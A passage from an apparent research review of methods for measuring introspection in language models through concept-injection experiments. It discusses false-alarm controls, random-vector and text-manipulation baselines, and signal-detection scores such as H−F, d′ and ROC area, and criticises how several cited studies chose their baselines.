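An upper limit on the false-alarm rate accounts for chance variation in a model's answers to one prompt, but not for changes to the prompt. With Gemma3-27B, changing only the trial number at the start of the question, such as "Trial 1", can matter. Macar and colleagues found no false alarms with the numbers 1 to 10, but some numbers outside that range caused them, including 30, which led to the reports of apples.

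Repeating one prompt makes the estimated false-alarm rate for that prompt more precise, but a researcher who wants to know how the model behaves more generally also has to vary the prompt. For example, a model might give a false alarm whenever the prompt numbers the trial 30, a detail nobody would expect to matter, and never otherwise. A million clean control trials that used only the numbers 1 to 10 would push the upper limit on the false-alarm rate almost to zero without revealing the problem. Using the numbers 1 to 30 equally often would give a rate of about 3%.

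Macar and colleagues did this for Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. Several changes left the false-alarm rate at zero, including telling the model that only 20% of trials were injections, and inviting it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The second change tests whether a model says "yes" only so that it can mention a word it is already inclined to produce. Two other changes raised false alarms and lowered detection in both models. One described an injected thought as a strong association, or something on the tip of the tongue. The other left out the explanation and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, much as Lindsey did with Opus 4.1. Gemma also falsely reported injected thoughts when the conversation was written as a story or as a dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob.

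A prompt can also push a model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, some prompts began by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which gave very few false alarms on plain control trials, often classified these trials as injections. When they could also answer that the text had been manipulated, neither model reliably distinguished the two kinds of interference. The paper concludes that the models may be detecting that something is irregular, rather than that someone has altered their activations.

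Not every irregularity in the text causes false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's scripted "Ok" with an unexplained word such as "Bread", and neither of their models gave a false alarm. An order to be obsessed with bread may affect a model much more than one stray word does. The two experiments also used different models and prompts, so comparing them doesn't show how strong an irregularity must be to cause a false alarm.

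In tests with images, the false-alarm rate can depend heavily on which picture the control trials use. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues paraphrased their prompt, Gemma3-27B reported an injected thought on 93% of pictures of objects, although nothing had been injected. It typically named an association, such as "temptation" for an apple. InternVL3.5-8B gave 150 false alarms in 151 trials even with the standard prompt. All of them came from pictures of objects, and none from the plain gray image used in the injection trials. Its detection rate on the injection trials was 8.7%. Subtracting the 99% false-alarm rate from that would be meaningless, because the two kinds of trial differ in the picture as well as in the injection.

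## False alarms when something is injected

In the control trials described so far, the researchers injected nothing, so those trials measure how often a model claims to notice a thought when its activations are in their ordinary state. Injection disturbs the activations, which may make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, or more willing to agree that something odd is going on. Control trials without an injection can't reveal either effect.

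Suppose that adding any vector to a model raises its chance of saying "yes" from zero to 30%, whatever the question. In Lindsey's experiment, this model would have a detection rate of 30% and no false alarms, however many control trials the researcher ran. Subtracting the false-alarm rate would therefore still leave 30%. But under injection, the model would also say "yes" 30% of the time to unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no".

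Researchers have tried several stronger controls, and each measures a different alternative explanation for a "yes":

| Control trial | What its "yes" rate measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing injected, usual question | Readiness to claim a thought in the ordinary state |
| Concept injected, unrelated question | A push towards "yes" on any question |
| Concept injected, similar question | A push towards "yes" on strange questions about minds and tampering |
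| Random vector injected, usual question | Reports that any disturbance would cause |
| Nothing injected, text that pushes a concept | Reports that an unusual state would cause, whatever its origin |

### Unrelated questions

Lindsey injected concepts into Opus 4.1 while asking it questions whose answer is plainly "no", and found that the injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often. So a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain that model's 20% success rate.

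It does seem to explain the result in a much smaller model. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, studied Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters). In the March 2026 version of the paper, they measured the model's logits, the raw scores for each possible next token before they are converted into probabilities. The logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" shows which answer the model favours and by how much. They counted a trial as correct if this difference was higher with an injection than without one, and by this measure up to 97.3% of trials were correct.

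A trial could count towards that figure without the model answering "yes", so the figure is not a detection rate. Without an injection, the gap averaged −3.96 logits, which makes "no" about 52 times as likely as "yes". Injection raised the gap by 3.19 on average, to −0.77 (a sum not in the paper), which still makes "no" about twice as likely. A general push towards "yes", however small, would score 100% on this measure if it occurred on every trial.

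Hahami and colleagues then repeated the injections while asking the model factual questions whose answer is "no". The gap rose by nearly the same amount. Across settings, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by an average of −0.01 logits. Subtracting the shift on factual questions removes the entire 97.3%.

The December 2025 version had no factual questions, and its conclusion was more favourable. Using Lindsey's prompt, Hahami and colleagues found that the model detected and named the concept on 20% of trials at the best setting. They presented this as an exact match with Anthropic's result, but they used only ten concepts and compared the 20% with an assumed chance rate of zero instead of a measured false-alarm rate.

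Two other tests in that version also had baselines that were too low or too high. In one, the model had to choose between the statement that the researcher had injected a thought about a particular word and the statement that the researcher had not. It was right at most 60% of the time, which Hahami and colleagues called barely above the 50% chance level. But every trial in the test, as they describe it, had an injection, so a model that always chose the first statement would have scored 100%.

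In the other task, the model had to classify an injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong. Its best result was 70%, against a stated chance level of 25%. But the strength in that setting was always 9, so the correct answer was always "moderate", and a model that said "moderate" every time would have scored 100%. Over all the settings, which included strengths 4, 9 and 16, the model was right 18.3% of the time.

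### One set of numbers, two conclusions

The same three researchers repeated the comparison in a paper from July 2026 about training small models to introspect. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected an injected thought at the first sentence of a text, and compared this with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. They used 40 combinations of layer and strength. For each one they calculated

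shift = (yes − no, with injection) − (yes − no, without injection),

where "yes" and "no" stand for the logits of those answers. The correlation between the shifts on the two kinds of question was again 0.999, and the average difference was −0.006 logits. The main text concludes that a general push towards "yes" explains the whole effect.

An appendix to the paper gives the same two figures but concludes the opposite, that the model's "yes" answers reflect genuine sensitivity to the injection. In the appendix, −0.006 is the average signal on the control question itself, which was whether the model believes that 1 + 1 = 3. The appendix's conclusion would be right if injection had no effect on that question and a large effect on the question about injected thoughts.

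The correlation can't be used to choose between these readings, because it would be 0.999 whether the detection question shifted by the same amount as the control question or by ten times as much. The sizes of the two shifts matter, and the main text reports that they were equal at every setting, with all the points on the diagonal of the graph. If they were equal and the control question didn't shift, then the detection question didn't either, and there would still be no sign of sensitivity.

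The appendix defines the signal as the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no", without subtracting the value before injection. By that definition, a signal near zero would mean that the model was about as likely to agree that 1 + 1 = 3 as to deny it. It is much more likely that −0.006 is the difference between the two shifts, as in the main text, and that the appendix mislabels it. The appendix also lists different layers and strengths, which would be very unlikely to produce the same figures to three decimal places.

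Two larger models behaved differently, rarely answering "yes" to unrelated questions during injection. For *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald put 20 such questions to Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B while injecting the ten concepts that each model detected most often. Each question had 750 injection trials per model. After excluding questions that a model already answered "yes" without an injection, the average "yes" rate was 1.8% for Qwen and 0.7% for Llama (the paper does not report these averages). Much of Qwen's average came from one question, "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which it said "yes" 22.7% of the time. Qwen also named "apple" in three quarters of its wrong guesses about the injected concept.

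On these questions, injection generally lowered the probability of "yes" relative to "no", but raised it in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. It also changed some answers that had been "yes". When Qwen was asked whether it could remember previous conversations, its answer was "yes" without an injection, but only 54% of the time with one. This effect looks more like general disruption than a push towards "yes".

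Hahami and colleagues suggest that the push may not arise in models with enough capacity. Llama 3.1 405B is in the same family as the 8-billion-parameter version and about 50 times as large, so the comparison fits their suggestion. However, the two teams also used different questions and measures.

The low averages for the larger models could hide higher "yes" rates at a few settings. Lederman and Mahowald pooled 15 layers and five strengths for Qwen. If a question had a "yes" rate of 16% at one layer and zero at the other 14, its average would be about 1%. A control has to use the same layer and strength as the detection rate it corrects.

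### Hands, cows and other models

Unrelated questions are also worded differently from the real one. Injection might push a model towards "yes" only after a prompt that introduces the idea of injected thoughts, and a question about penguins wouldn't reveal that effect.

Lederman and Mahowald therefore kept the structure of the prompt and changed its subject. In one version, the researcher claimed to be able to give the model the sensation of having hands, and asked whether it had hands it could feel. In another, the researcher asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Each prompt gave the same fifty-fifty odds, and the right answer was always "no". Without an injection, Qwen always answered "no" to the cow question.

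With a concept injected at layer 30 and strength 6, the model said "yes" to the question about hands 29% of the time and to the question about the cow 16.3% of the time. Its detection rate for injections at layer 30, averaged over five strengths, was 53.9%. The last column below was calculated for this report and is approximate, because the rates for the two new controls cover only one strength.

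| Baseline for Qwen3-235B, layer 30 | "Yes" rate | Detection rate minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing injected, usual question | 0% | 54 points |
| Concept injected, question about the cow | 16.3% | 38 points |
| Concept injected, question about hands | 29% | 25 points |

The choice of baseline can cut the corrected score by more than half. Lederman and Mahowald note that neither control reached the detection rate at the layers they tested, 20 to 30. They think injection makes the model somewhat more willing to affirm strange claims, particularly plausible ones, and that the remaining difference is consistent with the model having genuine access to its internal state.

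But if plausibility raises the "yes" rate, the question about injected thoughts would get more "yes" answers for a reason unrelated to introspection, because a researcher can inject a thought but can't give a language model hands. A model that was merely more agreeable under injection might say "yes" most often to the most believable claim. A better control question would be about something equally believable that the model has no way of knowing.

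Lederman and Mahowald also ran a control of this kind. They showed Qwen and Llama a transcript of the usual experiment, told them that it involved another AI model, and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into that model. Throughout, they injected a concept into the model reading the transcript. At many layers, the reading model reported an injection in the other model as often as in itself, and at some strengths more often. Qwen reported injections in itself clearly more often only when the concept was injected at layers 20 to 35 and strengths 5 and 6.

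This range includes layer 30, where Qwen's detection rate was highest, but not layer 70, where Qwen named the right concept most often. A "yes" at most later layers is therefore poor evidence that the model detected anything about itself.

This control arguably subtracts too much. A model might notice a real disturbance in its own activations but wrongly attribute it to the model in the transcript, because the question is about that model. The "yes" rate alone doesn't show whether the model made this mistake or the disturbance just made it more likely to say "yes".

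### Why Lederman and Mahowald changed their interpretation

At some layers, the model reported injections in itself more often than in another model. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald drew a stronger conclusion from this, arguing that at those layers the model had direct access to its own state and was not just inferring that something was wrong. They later noticed that the two prompts also differed in length. The usual prompt, which asks the model about itself, is a short conversation, while the question about another model follows a long transcript with an introduction.

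To test whether length mattered, they wrote long prompts about the model itself. Qwen read the same transcript, now described as a conversation between a researcher and "yourself". They tried three wordings, one of which asked the model to answer based on its current internals. All three gave low rates of "yes" at the early layers, similar to the rates for questions about another model. With long prompts, then, it made little difference which model the question was about.

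They also tried a short prompt about another model. It addressed Qwen by name, introduced a second participant called Chat, and asked Qwen whether it detected a thought injected into Chat. The "yes" rate was much higher than with the long transcript, though often still well below the rate for questions about Qwen itself. This gap partly supports their original view. But the unfamiliar roles and the sensitivity to wording made them less confident, and they withdrew the claim of direct access.

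Lederman and Mahowald still maintain that the models detect something unusual through an internal mechanism, but the size of the effect is now harder to state. Subtracting the rate for the long prompt about another model from the rate for the short prompt gives a net score that is too high, because part of the difference comes from prompt length. The short prompt about Chat is a closer match, but they report it for Qwen at only one injection strength.

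### Random vectors

Another approach keeps the original question but injects a random vector, which disturbs the activations without representing any chosen concept. If a model reports an injection as often for random vectors as for concept vectors, its reports can't depend on the presence of a concept.

Lindsey injected random vectors into Opus 4.1, and the model reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. This is a clear increase over the zero false alarms in 100 uninjected trials. The 95% interval for the 9% rate is about 4% to 16% (a calculation not in the paper).

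The 9% rate for random vectors should be compared with the detection rate for concept vectors, not subtracted from the headline 20%. The 20% also requires the model to name the right concept, and a random vector has no right concept to name. Even that unfair subtraction leaves 11 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 25 points if the 20% comes from 50 trials. The two kinds of vector also need to disturb the model about equally, and two vectors of the same length may not do so.

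Whether those nine reports are false alarms depends on what the model is supposed to detect. They are false if it is supposed to notice injected concepts, because the vector represented no chosen concept, but correct if it is supposed to notice tampering with its activations. A researcher who wants to use such reports to detect tampering has no reason to subtract them.

### Text that imitates an injection

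In an experiment with only ordinary and injected trials, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel make this point in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, revised in May 2026. Their prompts about being obsessed with a concept, a condition they call "gaslight", separate the two, because nobody touched the activations on those trials. The figures below are the shares of each kind of trial that a model classified as an injection, when its only choices were an injection or nothing:

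| Model | Nothing done | Text manipulation | Real injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 48.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0% | 3.8% | 0% |

Gemma's net detection score is 10.9 points when ordinary control trials are the baseline and −37.6 when the text manipulation is the baseline. With the same change in baseline, Llama's net score falls from about 16 points to 3.

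Negative scores like Gemma's shouldn't be taken too literally. A page of text about how everything revolves around olives may disrupt a model far more than the injection did. With only two choices, a model that recognised the interference had no accurate way to report it, and "You injected a thought" may have been the closest option.

Singh and colleagues therefore also ran the test with a third choice, manipulation of the prompt. With a prompt written as a conversation, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

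| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Text manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model detected most of the injections in some form, but identified the text as the cause almost as often as an injection. It answered "text manipulation" more often on injection trials than on trials where the text was actually the cause. This fits the paper's conclusion that the models detect something irregular.

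The same figures are consistent with a weaker kind of discrimination. Among the trials on which the model reported any interference, it chose "injection" 52% of the time when there was one and 38% of the time when the text was the cause (calculations not in the paper). The difference is in the right direction but small, and the paper reports a spread of 14.6 points around the 40.2%.

Singh and colleagues note that they couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used, that their results vary with the wording of the prompt, and that some of the models they tested did not reproduce Lindsey's basic finding. They argue only that the current evidence fails to establish introspection in language models, and they don't rule out that it could emerge.

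They also set a demanding standard, under which a model introspects only if it represents its own state as a state of its own. Even perfect scores with three choices wouldn't prove that. They give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers at some layer grow too large, which could be very accurate without monitoring anything in their sense. Lindsey defines introspective awareness by what it does, and Lederman and Mahowald are willing to count detecting an unspecified anomaly as introspection. For them, the text manipulation narrows down what the model detects but doesn't show that it detects nothing.

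### Asking where instead of whether

Another remedy is to ask the model to choose between options instead of answering yes or no. In the March 2026 version of their first paper, Hahami and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, the same model whose "yes" answers contained no sign of introspection. They showed it ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into the activations for one of them, and asked which one it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. In a second test, they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. The model was right 83% of the time, against 50% by chance.

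A general push towards "yes" can't produce these results. The model's answer is the sentence number with the highest logit. If injection adds the same amount to every number's logit, the same number still has the highest one, so the answer doesn't change.

The design also controls for a model's preference for particular sentences. The researchers keep the ten sentences fixed and inject into each in turn. A model that ignores the injection gives the same answer all ten times, perhaps because it favors the first sentence or because the fourth is oddly worded, and is right once, which is 10%. In the test of strength, the researchers inject at two different strengths, such as 7 in one sentence and 3 in the other, and then swap them. A model that ignores the strengths gives the same answer both times and is right once, which is 50%. A model can score higher only if its answers depend on where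 the injection is or how strong it is.

Results with this method vary widely. In their paper on training, Hahami and colleagues first tested six untrained models. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters picked the right sentence out of five at most 20%, about 65% and about 88% of the time, respectively, where chance is 20%. Three Gemma models picked the stronger of two injections of the same abstract concept about 85% to 95% of the time. These figures are for each model's best layer and injection strength. In a separate evaluation with ten sentences, averaged over many layers and strengths, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was right only 16.8% of the time.

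Its average in the test of strength was 44.1%, and that of the smallest Llama was 30.2%. A model that ignored the injections would score 50%, so these averages suggest that at many settings the injections made the models more likely to choose the sentence with the weaker injection. Perhaps a very strong injection damages a sentence so badly that the model tends to choose the other one.

The method rules out a bias towards "yes", but not a bias towards a particular sentence. An injection into the seventh sentence might make it stand out, so that the model would answer "7" to almost any question about which sentence is special. To check, a researcher could repeat the injections and ask which sentence is the most surprising, or the best written. If the model chose the injected sentence just as often, its 88% would measure how conspicuous the injection made the sentence, not whether the model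 recognised an injected thought.

The question also tells the model that there is an injection, so the model never has to decide whether to report one. This avoids false alarms, but it means the test doesn't measure the ability Lindsey set out to measure. A model could find the right sentence 88% of the time and still never mention an injected thought when asked openly.

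## Scores that adjust for false alarms

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate fully describe how a model answers a yes-or-no question, but readers usually want one number. Several formulas combine the two rates, but they can rank two models differently because each is based on a different assumption about how a model guesses.

Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, illustrate the problem with two invented people. Tim recognises 90% of the pictures he has seen and wrongly claims to recognise 50% of new ones. John's rates are 80% and 15%, and he has the better memory by all the usual scores. But Tim may only be less cautious. In their example, a more cautious Tim recognises 85% of the old pictures and wrongly accepts 10% of the new ones, which is better than John on both counts. A fair comparison depends on what Tim's hit rate would be if he had fewer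 false alarms. We can't tell that from his actual answers, so every score relies on an assumption about it.

Below, H is the hit rate (for concept injection, the detection rate) and F is the false-alarm rate.

### If a model either knows or guesses

The simplest score, H − F, is zero when a model says "yes" equally often on both kinds of trial and 1 when it makes no mistakes. W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 for rating medical tests, and C. S. Peirce had published the same formula in 1884.

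One can derive it by supposing that a model either knows the answer or has no idea. Let *p* be the chance that it knows, on either kind of trial, and let *g* be the chance that it says "yes" when it doesn't know. Then

H = *p* + (1 − *p*)*g*

F = (1 − *p*)*g*

and subtracting gives H − F = *p*, the share of trials on which the model knows.

Now suppose that a model can be sure that a thought is present but never sure that one is absent. It then guesses on every control trial, so F = *g* and H = *p* + (1 − *p*)F. Solving for *p* gives the guessing correction:

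*p* = (H − F)/(1 − F)

With 60% hits and 20% false alarms, H − F is 40% and the guessing correction gives 50%. Brady and colleagues, citing a 1953 work by Blackwell, use "standard correction for guessing" for plain H − F, while other writers use it for the version with the denominator. When F is zero, both formulas give H.

The same reasoning covers forced choice, where a model has to pick one of *m* options. If it knows the answer with chance *p* and otherwise picks at random, its accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/*m*, so

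*p* = (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance), where chance = 1/*m*.

The small Llama model found the right sentence out of ten 88% of the time, which the formula adjusts to 87%. Its 83% in choosing the stronger of two injections falls further, to 66%, because a guess is right one time in two rather than one in ten. The formula assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among all the options. A model that could always narrow ten sentences down to two and then guessed would be right half the time and score 44%, although it never knew the answer.

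Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers on the two kinds of trial:

balanced accuracy = [H + (1 − F)]/2 = 0.5 + (H − F)/2

The right-hand side is also the formula for percent correct in a University of Birmingham handout on signal detection, where the two kinds of trial are equally common. Balanced accuracy is H − F on a different scale, so the two always rank models in the same order. Its advantage over ordinary accuracy is that it doesn't depend on the mix of trials. A model with 20% hits and no false alarms has an ordinary accuracy of 73% with 50 injection and 100 control trials, but 47% with 200 injection and 100 control trials. Its balanced accuracy is 60% in both cases.

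Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure how far two raters agree beyond chance. Here one "rater" is the model and the other is the true state of each trial:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often a model would be right if it kept its overall share of "yes" answers but scattered them at random over the trials. If *π* is the share of injection trials and *q* is the overall share of "yes" answers, chance agreement is *πq* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *q*). With equal numbers of injection and control trials, this is always 0.5 and kappa equals H − F. With other mixes, kappa can change even when the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. A model with 20% hits and no false alarms has a kappa of 0.20 with equal numbers, 0.25 with 50 injection and 100 control trials, and 0.14 with 200 injection and 100 control trials. This makes kappa a poor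 choice for concept injection, where the researcher decides the mix and often runs far more injection trials than controls.

### If the evidence comes in degrees

Signal detection theory replaces the all-or-none assumption with evidence that varies continuously. The model says "yes" on a trial if its evidence for an injected thought exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Injection raises the evidence on average, but the distributions of evidence for injection and control trials overlap, so the model says "yes" on some control trials and "no" on some injection trials.

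Measure the evidence so that control trials follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that injection trials follow the same curve shifted up by d′. If the criterion is at *k*, the false-alarm rate is the area of the control curve above *k*. Let z be the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

z(F) = −*k* and z(H) = d′ − *k*, so d′ = z(H) − z(F).

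The difference between the two z-scores, d′, does not depend on the criterion. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), a standard guide for psychologists, gives an example in which the signal and noise means are two standard deviations apart and the criterion is 0.5 standard deviations above the noise mean. The hit rate is 93.32% and the false-alarm rate is 30.85%. Their z-scores are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2, which matches the distance between the means. A more cautious but equally sensitive observer would have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, but the same d′. Under this theory, H − F and percent correct depend on both how well someone can tell the trials apart and how readily they say "yes".

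A companion measure gives the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the two curves:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means a bias towards answering "no". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies both measures to language models' decisions about when to act, and counts a hit when a model acts and should have. *Represented but misread* (2026) concludes that the criterion belongs to the model and the prompt together, not to the model alone. Its prompts stated what share of a set of texts came from AI. The base models gave this information too little weight, and two of the models with further training gave it too much, by an amount that depended on the wording. So if two labs test the same model with different prompts, a difference in H − F may come entirely from the criterion.

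The normal-curve assumption may not hold for concept injection either. d′ is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no answers alone can't test this. Control trials often repeat the same prompt almost word for word, so the evidence should vary little between them. Injection trials also differ by concept, and some concepts are far easier to detect than others, so the injection curve should be wider.

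One experiment gives some sign that the evidence is graded. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues moved the average vector of the concepts that Gemma3-27B rarely detected step by step towards the average of those it often detected. The detection rate rose along an S-shaped curve. A threshold on graded evidence would produce such a curve, but so would an all-or-none process whose chance of success rises along the way. The two theories differ in how hits and false alarms should change together as a model becomes more willing to say "yes".

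### The area under the ROC curve

A plot of H against F for every possible criterion is called a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen injection trial shows more evidence than a randomly chosen control trial. An area of 0.5 means that the evidence doesn't distinguish them at all, and 1 means that it does so perfectly. If the d′ assumptions hold, the difference between the two amounts of evidence has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so

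area = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the curve back into a share.

Measuring the whole ROC curve removes the need to assume its shape, but one pair of hit and false-alarm rates gives only one point on it. If straight lines join that point to the curve's two endpoints, the area under them equals the balanced accuracy, and any concave curve through the point has at least that area. For 20% hits and no false alarms, the true area could be anywhere from 0.60 to nearly 1.

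People can supply more points on an ROC curve by rating their confidence. With a language model, a researcher can read the probability of "yes" directly and sort the trials by it. This requires varied control prompts, because an identical prompt gives the same probability every time.

The area under the curve corrects for a model's threshold for saying "yes", but no formula can remove a bias that the control trials don't contain. Hahami and colleagues reported 97.3% for a small Llama model. That figure is close to an area under the curve, because it compares scores with and without an injection, but a general push towards "yes" accounted for all of it.

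### Zero false alarms

z(0) is minus infinity, so a model with no false alarms has an infinite d′. Researchers avoid this by adjusting the counts slightly. The log-linear correction adds half a "yes" and one trial:

corrected F = (false alarms + 0.5)/(control trials + 1)

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this rule to people's judgments of whether they had talked to an AI. Another common rule replaces a rate of zero with 0.5/*n*. *Post-encoding task engagement not attentional load is detrimental to awake consolidation* uses it in research on human memory. For 100 control trials, the two rules replace zero with 0.495% and 0.5%, so the choice between them hardly matters.

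The number of control trials matters much more. For a model with 20% hits and no false alarms, the log-linear correction gives these worked values:

| Control trials, all answered "no" | d′ |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 |

The model behaves identically in every row. If F were instead 3.6%, the upper limit for 100 clean trials, d′ would be about 1.0. When F is zero, d′ therefore depends on how many clean trials the researcher ran as well as on the model's ability.

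A similar problem arises when hit rates are close to their maximum. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models whether they had imagined or perceived pairs of items. The models recognised nearly all the imagined pairs, so the paper warns that differences in d′ between them reflect only their false alarms. The production Claude models all had zero false alarms, so differences in d′ between them would reflect only their hits.

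### One d′, two very different net scores

The table below applies the formulas to five pairs of rates. The Opus 4.1 row treats the 20% detect-and-name rate as a hit rate. The second pair is a teaching example from Woodruff's *Signal Detection Theory (SDT)*, and the Gemma rates come from Macar and colleagues. All the scores are worked calculations that use the log-linear correction only where F is zero.

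| Example | H | F | H − F | (H − F)/(1 − F) | Balanced accuracy | d′ | Area, from d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, 100 controls | 20% | 0% | 20 points | 20% | 60% | 1.74 | 0.89 |
| Woodruff's example | 69% | 10.6% | 58 points | 65% | 79% | 1.74 | 0.89 |
| Gemma3-27B, if 100 controls | 10.8% | 0% | 11 points | 11% | 55% | 1.34 | 0.83 |
| Gemma3-27B, if 1,000 controls | 10.8% | 0% | 11 points | 11% | 55% | 2.05 | 0.93 |
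| Gemma3-27B, refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 57 points | 61% | 78% | 1.81 | 0.90 |

With equal numbers of injection and control trials, kappa would match the H − F column.

The first two rows have the same d′, but the second row's net score is almost three times the first's. According to signal detection theory, the two observers have the same ability, and the first is just much more cautious (its c is 1.7, against 0.4 for the second). According to the all-or-none theories, the second observer is far better.

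The theories also predict different hit rates if the cautious model became more willing to say "yes". Suppose a new prompt raised the model's false-alarm rate from zero to 10.6% without changing what it can detect. Its hit rate would rise to 31% if H − F stayed constant, 28% if the guessing correction stayed constant, and 69% if d′ stayed constant. A researcher could test these predictions by varying only the instructions about how cautious to be.

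### Did suppressing refusals improve detection?

The Gemma rows come close to such a test. They compare the model at strength 2 before and after Macar and colleagues suppressed its refusal behaviour. Detection improved greatly by H − F, but whether it improved by d′ depends on how many control trials were used to measure the false-alarm rate of zero before suppression. If there were 100, d′ rises from 1.34 to 1.81; if there were 1,000, it falls from 2.05 to 1.81, and the two versions tie at about 430.

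The theories also predict different hit rates if the change only made the model readier to say "yes". At a false-alarm rate of 7.3%, the all-or-none formulas predict a hit rate of 17% or 18%. Holding d′ constant predicts 46% if there were 100 control trials and 73% if there were 1,000. The actual rate was 63.8%, which is between the two constant-d′ predictions and far above the all-or-none ones. A lower criterion could therefore explain the whole improvement if the evidence is graded, but not if detection is all-or-none. In that case, the model must have gained real ability, or at least become able to report what it had previously detected and denied.

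Macar and colleagues describe introspection as "underelicited", meaning that ordinary prompting fails to bring it out. A lower criterion would fit that description quite well, but it would not support the stronger claim that the altered model tells injection trials from control trials better than the original did. They would need many more control trials, or graded answers from both versions, to settle the question.

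Psychologists have found the same disagreement in real data. *Reward conditioning may not have an effect on category-specific memory* reports effects of reward on people's memory for categories of pictures when memory is scored with H − F, but not with d′. The researchers couldn't fully explain the discrepancy and urged others to report both scores.

### When hits need the right name and false alarms don't

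Lindsey's net score for each Claude model is N − F, where N is the rate at which the model both detects the injected concept and names it correctly. This differs from H − F because a detection must include the right name to count on injection trials, but not on control trials.

Because of this mismatch, zero doesn't consistently mean "no better than chance". For example, two hypothetical models might both say "yes" on 40% of trials whether or not there has been an injection, so neither can detect injections. If the first names a random word from the list of 50, it is right on 0.8% of injection trials and scores −39 points. If the second names the right concept whenever it says "yes" on an injection trial, because the injected vector pushes it towards that word, it scores zero.

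There is a good reason for the mismatch, though, because steering can lead a model to the right name without any detection. A model that says "yes" at random could therefore have an N as high as F, but no higher, apart from sampling error. N can never exceed H, so N − F can never exceed H − F. A positive score is therefore solid evidence of detection, subject to the usual doubts about what the control trials leave out, but a negative score shows very little.

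Requiring false alarms to name the right concept too would be worse. A researcher could do this by assigning each control trial a random word from the list and counting a false alarm only if the model named that word. The hypothetical model that gets its names from steering would then have a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% and a net score of 39 points, even though it detects nothing.

A fairer baseline is F multiplied by the chance that the model names the right concept once it has said "yes". The forced naming rate, which researchers measure by writing the model's "yes" themselves, estimates that chance. If F is 40% and the forced naming rate is 50%, random "yes" answers would produce an N of 20%, and only the excess over 20% would count as evidence of detection.

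Every version of the score leaves Opus 4.1's 20% unchanged, because F was zero. The choice of version matters a lot for Gemma with refusals suppressed. Its detect-and-name rate rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, so Lindsey's score would rise by about 12 points, from 4.6 to 16.8, while H − F rises by about 46.

### More correct names, worse detection

Macar and colleagues report H − F and the detect-and-name rate side by side for versions of OLMo-3.1-32B. They started from the copy that had learned to imitate example answers and trained it further in different ways on 5,000 pairs of answers, each with a preferred and a rejected one. These are some of their results:

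| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | H − F, in points | Detect-and-name rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to favour the preferred answers | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Official preference-trained copy | +9.8 | 3.5% |
| Same training, with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| Official imitation-stage copy | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Imitated the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| Imitated them, with a penalty for drifting from the starting copy | −15.6 | 4.8% |
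| Learned to favour the rejected answers | −21.8 | 1.0% |

Judged by the detect-and-name rate alone, both ways of imitating the preferred answers are better than the official preference training, but both leave the model saying "yes" less often on injection trials than on control trials. The version trained with randomly assigned preferences has almost the same detect-and-name rate as the official preference-trained copy, but almost no ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart.

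The version that imitated the preferred answers had a detection rate of at least 4.6%, since every named concept is also a detection. Its false-alarm rate was 13.5 points higher, so it was at least 18.1%. Readers can't recover the two rates from H − F alone, and d′ depends on them. Detection and false-alarm rates of 5% and 18.5% would give a d′ of −0.75, while 45% and 58.5% would give −0.34. If H and F are reported separately, along with the number of trials, readers can calculate any score they like.

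### One document, several scores

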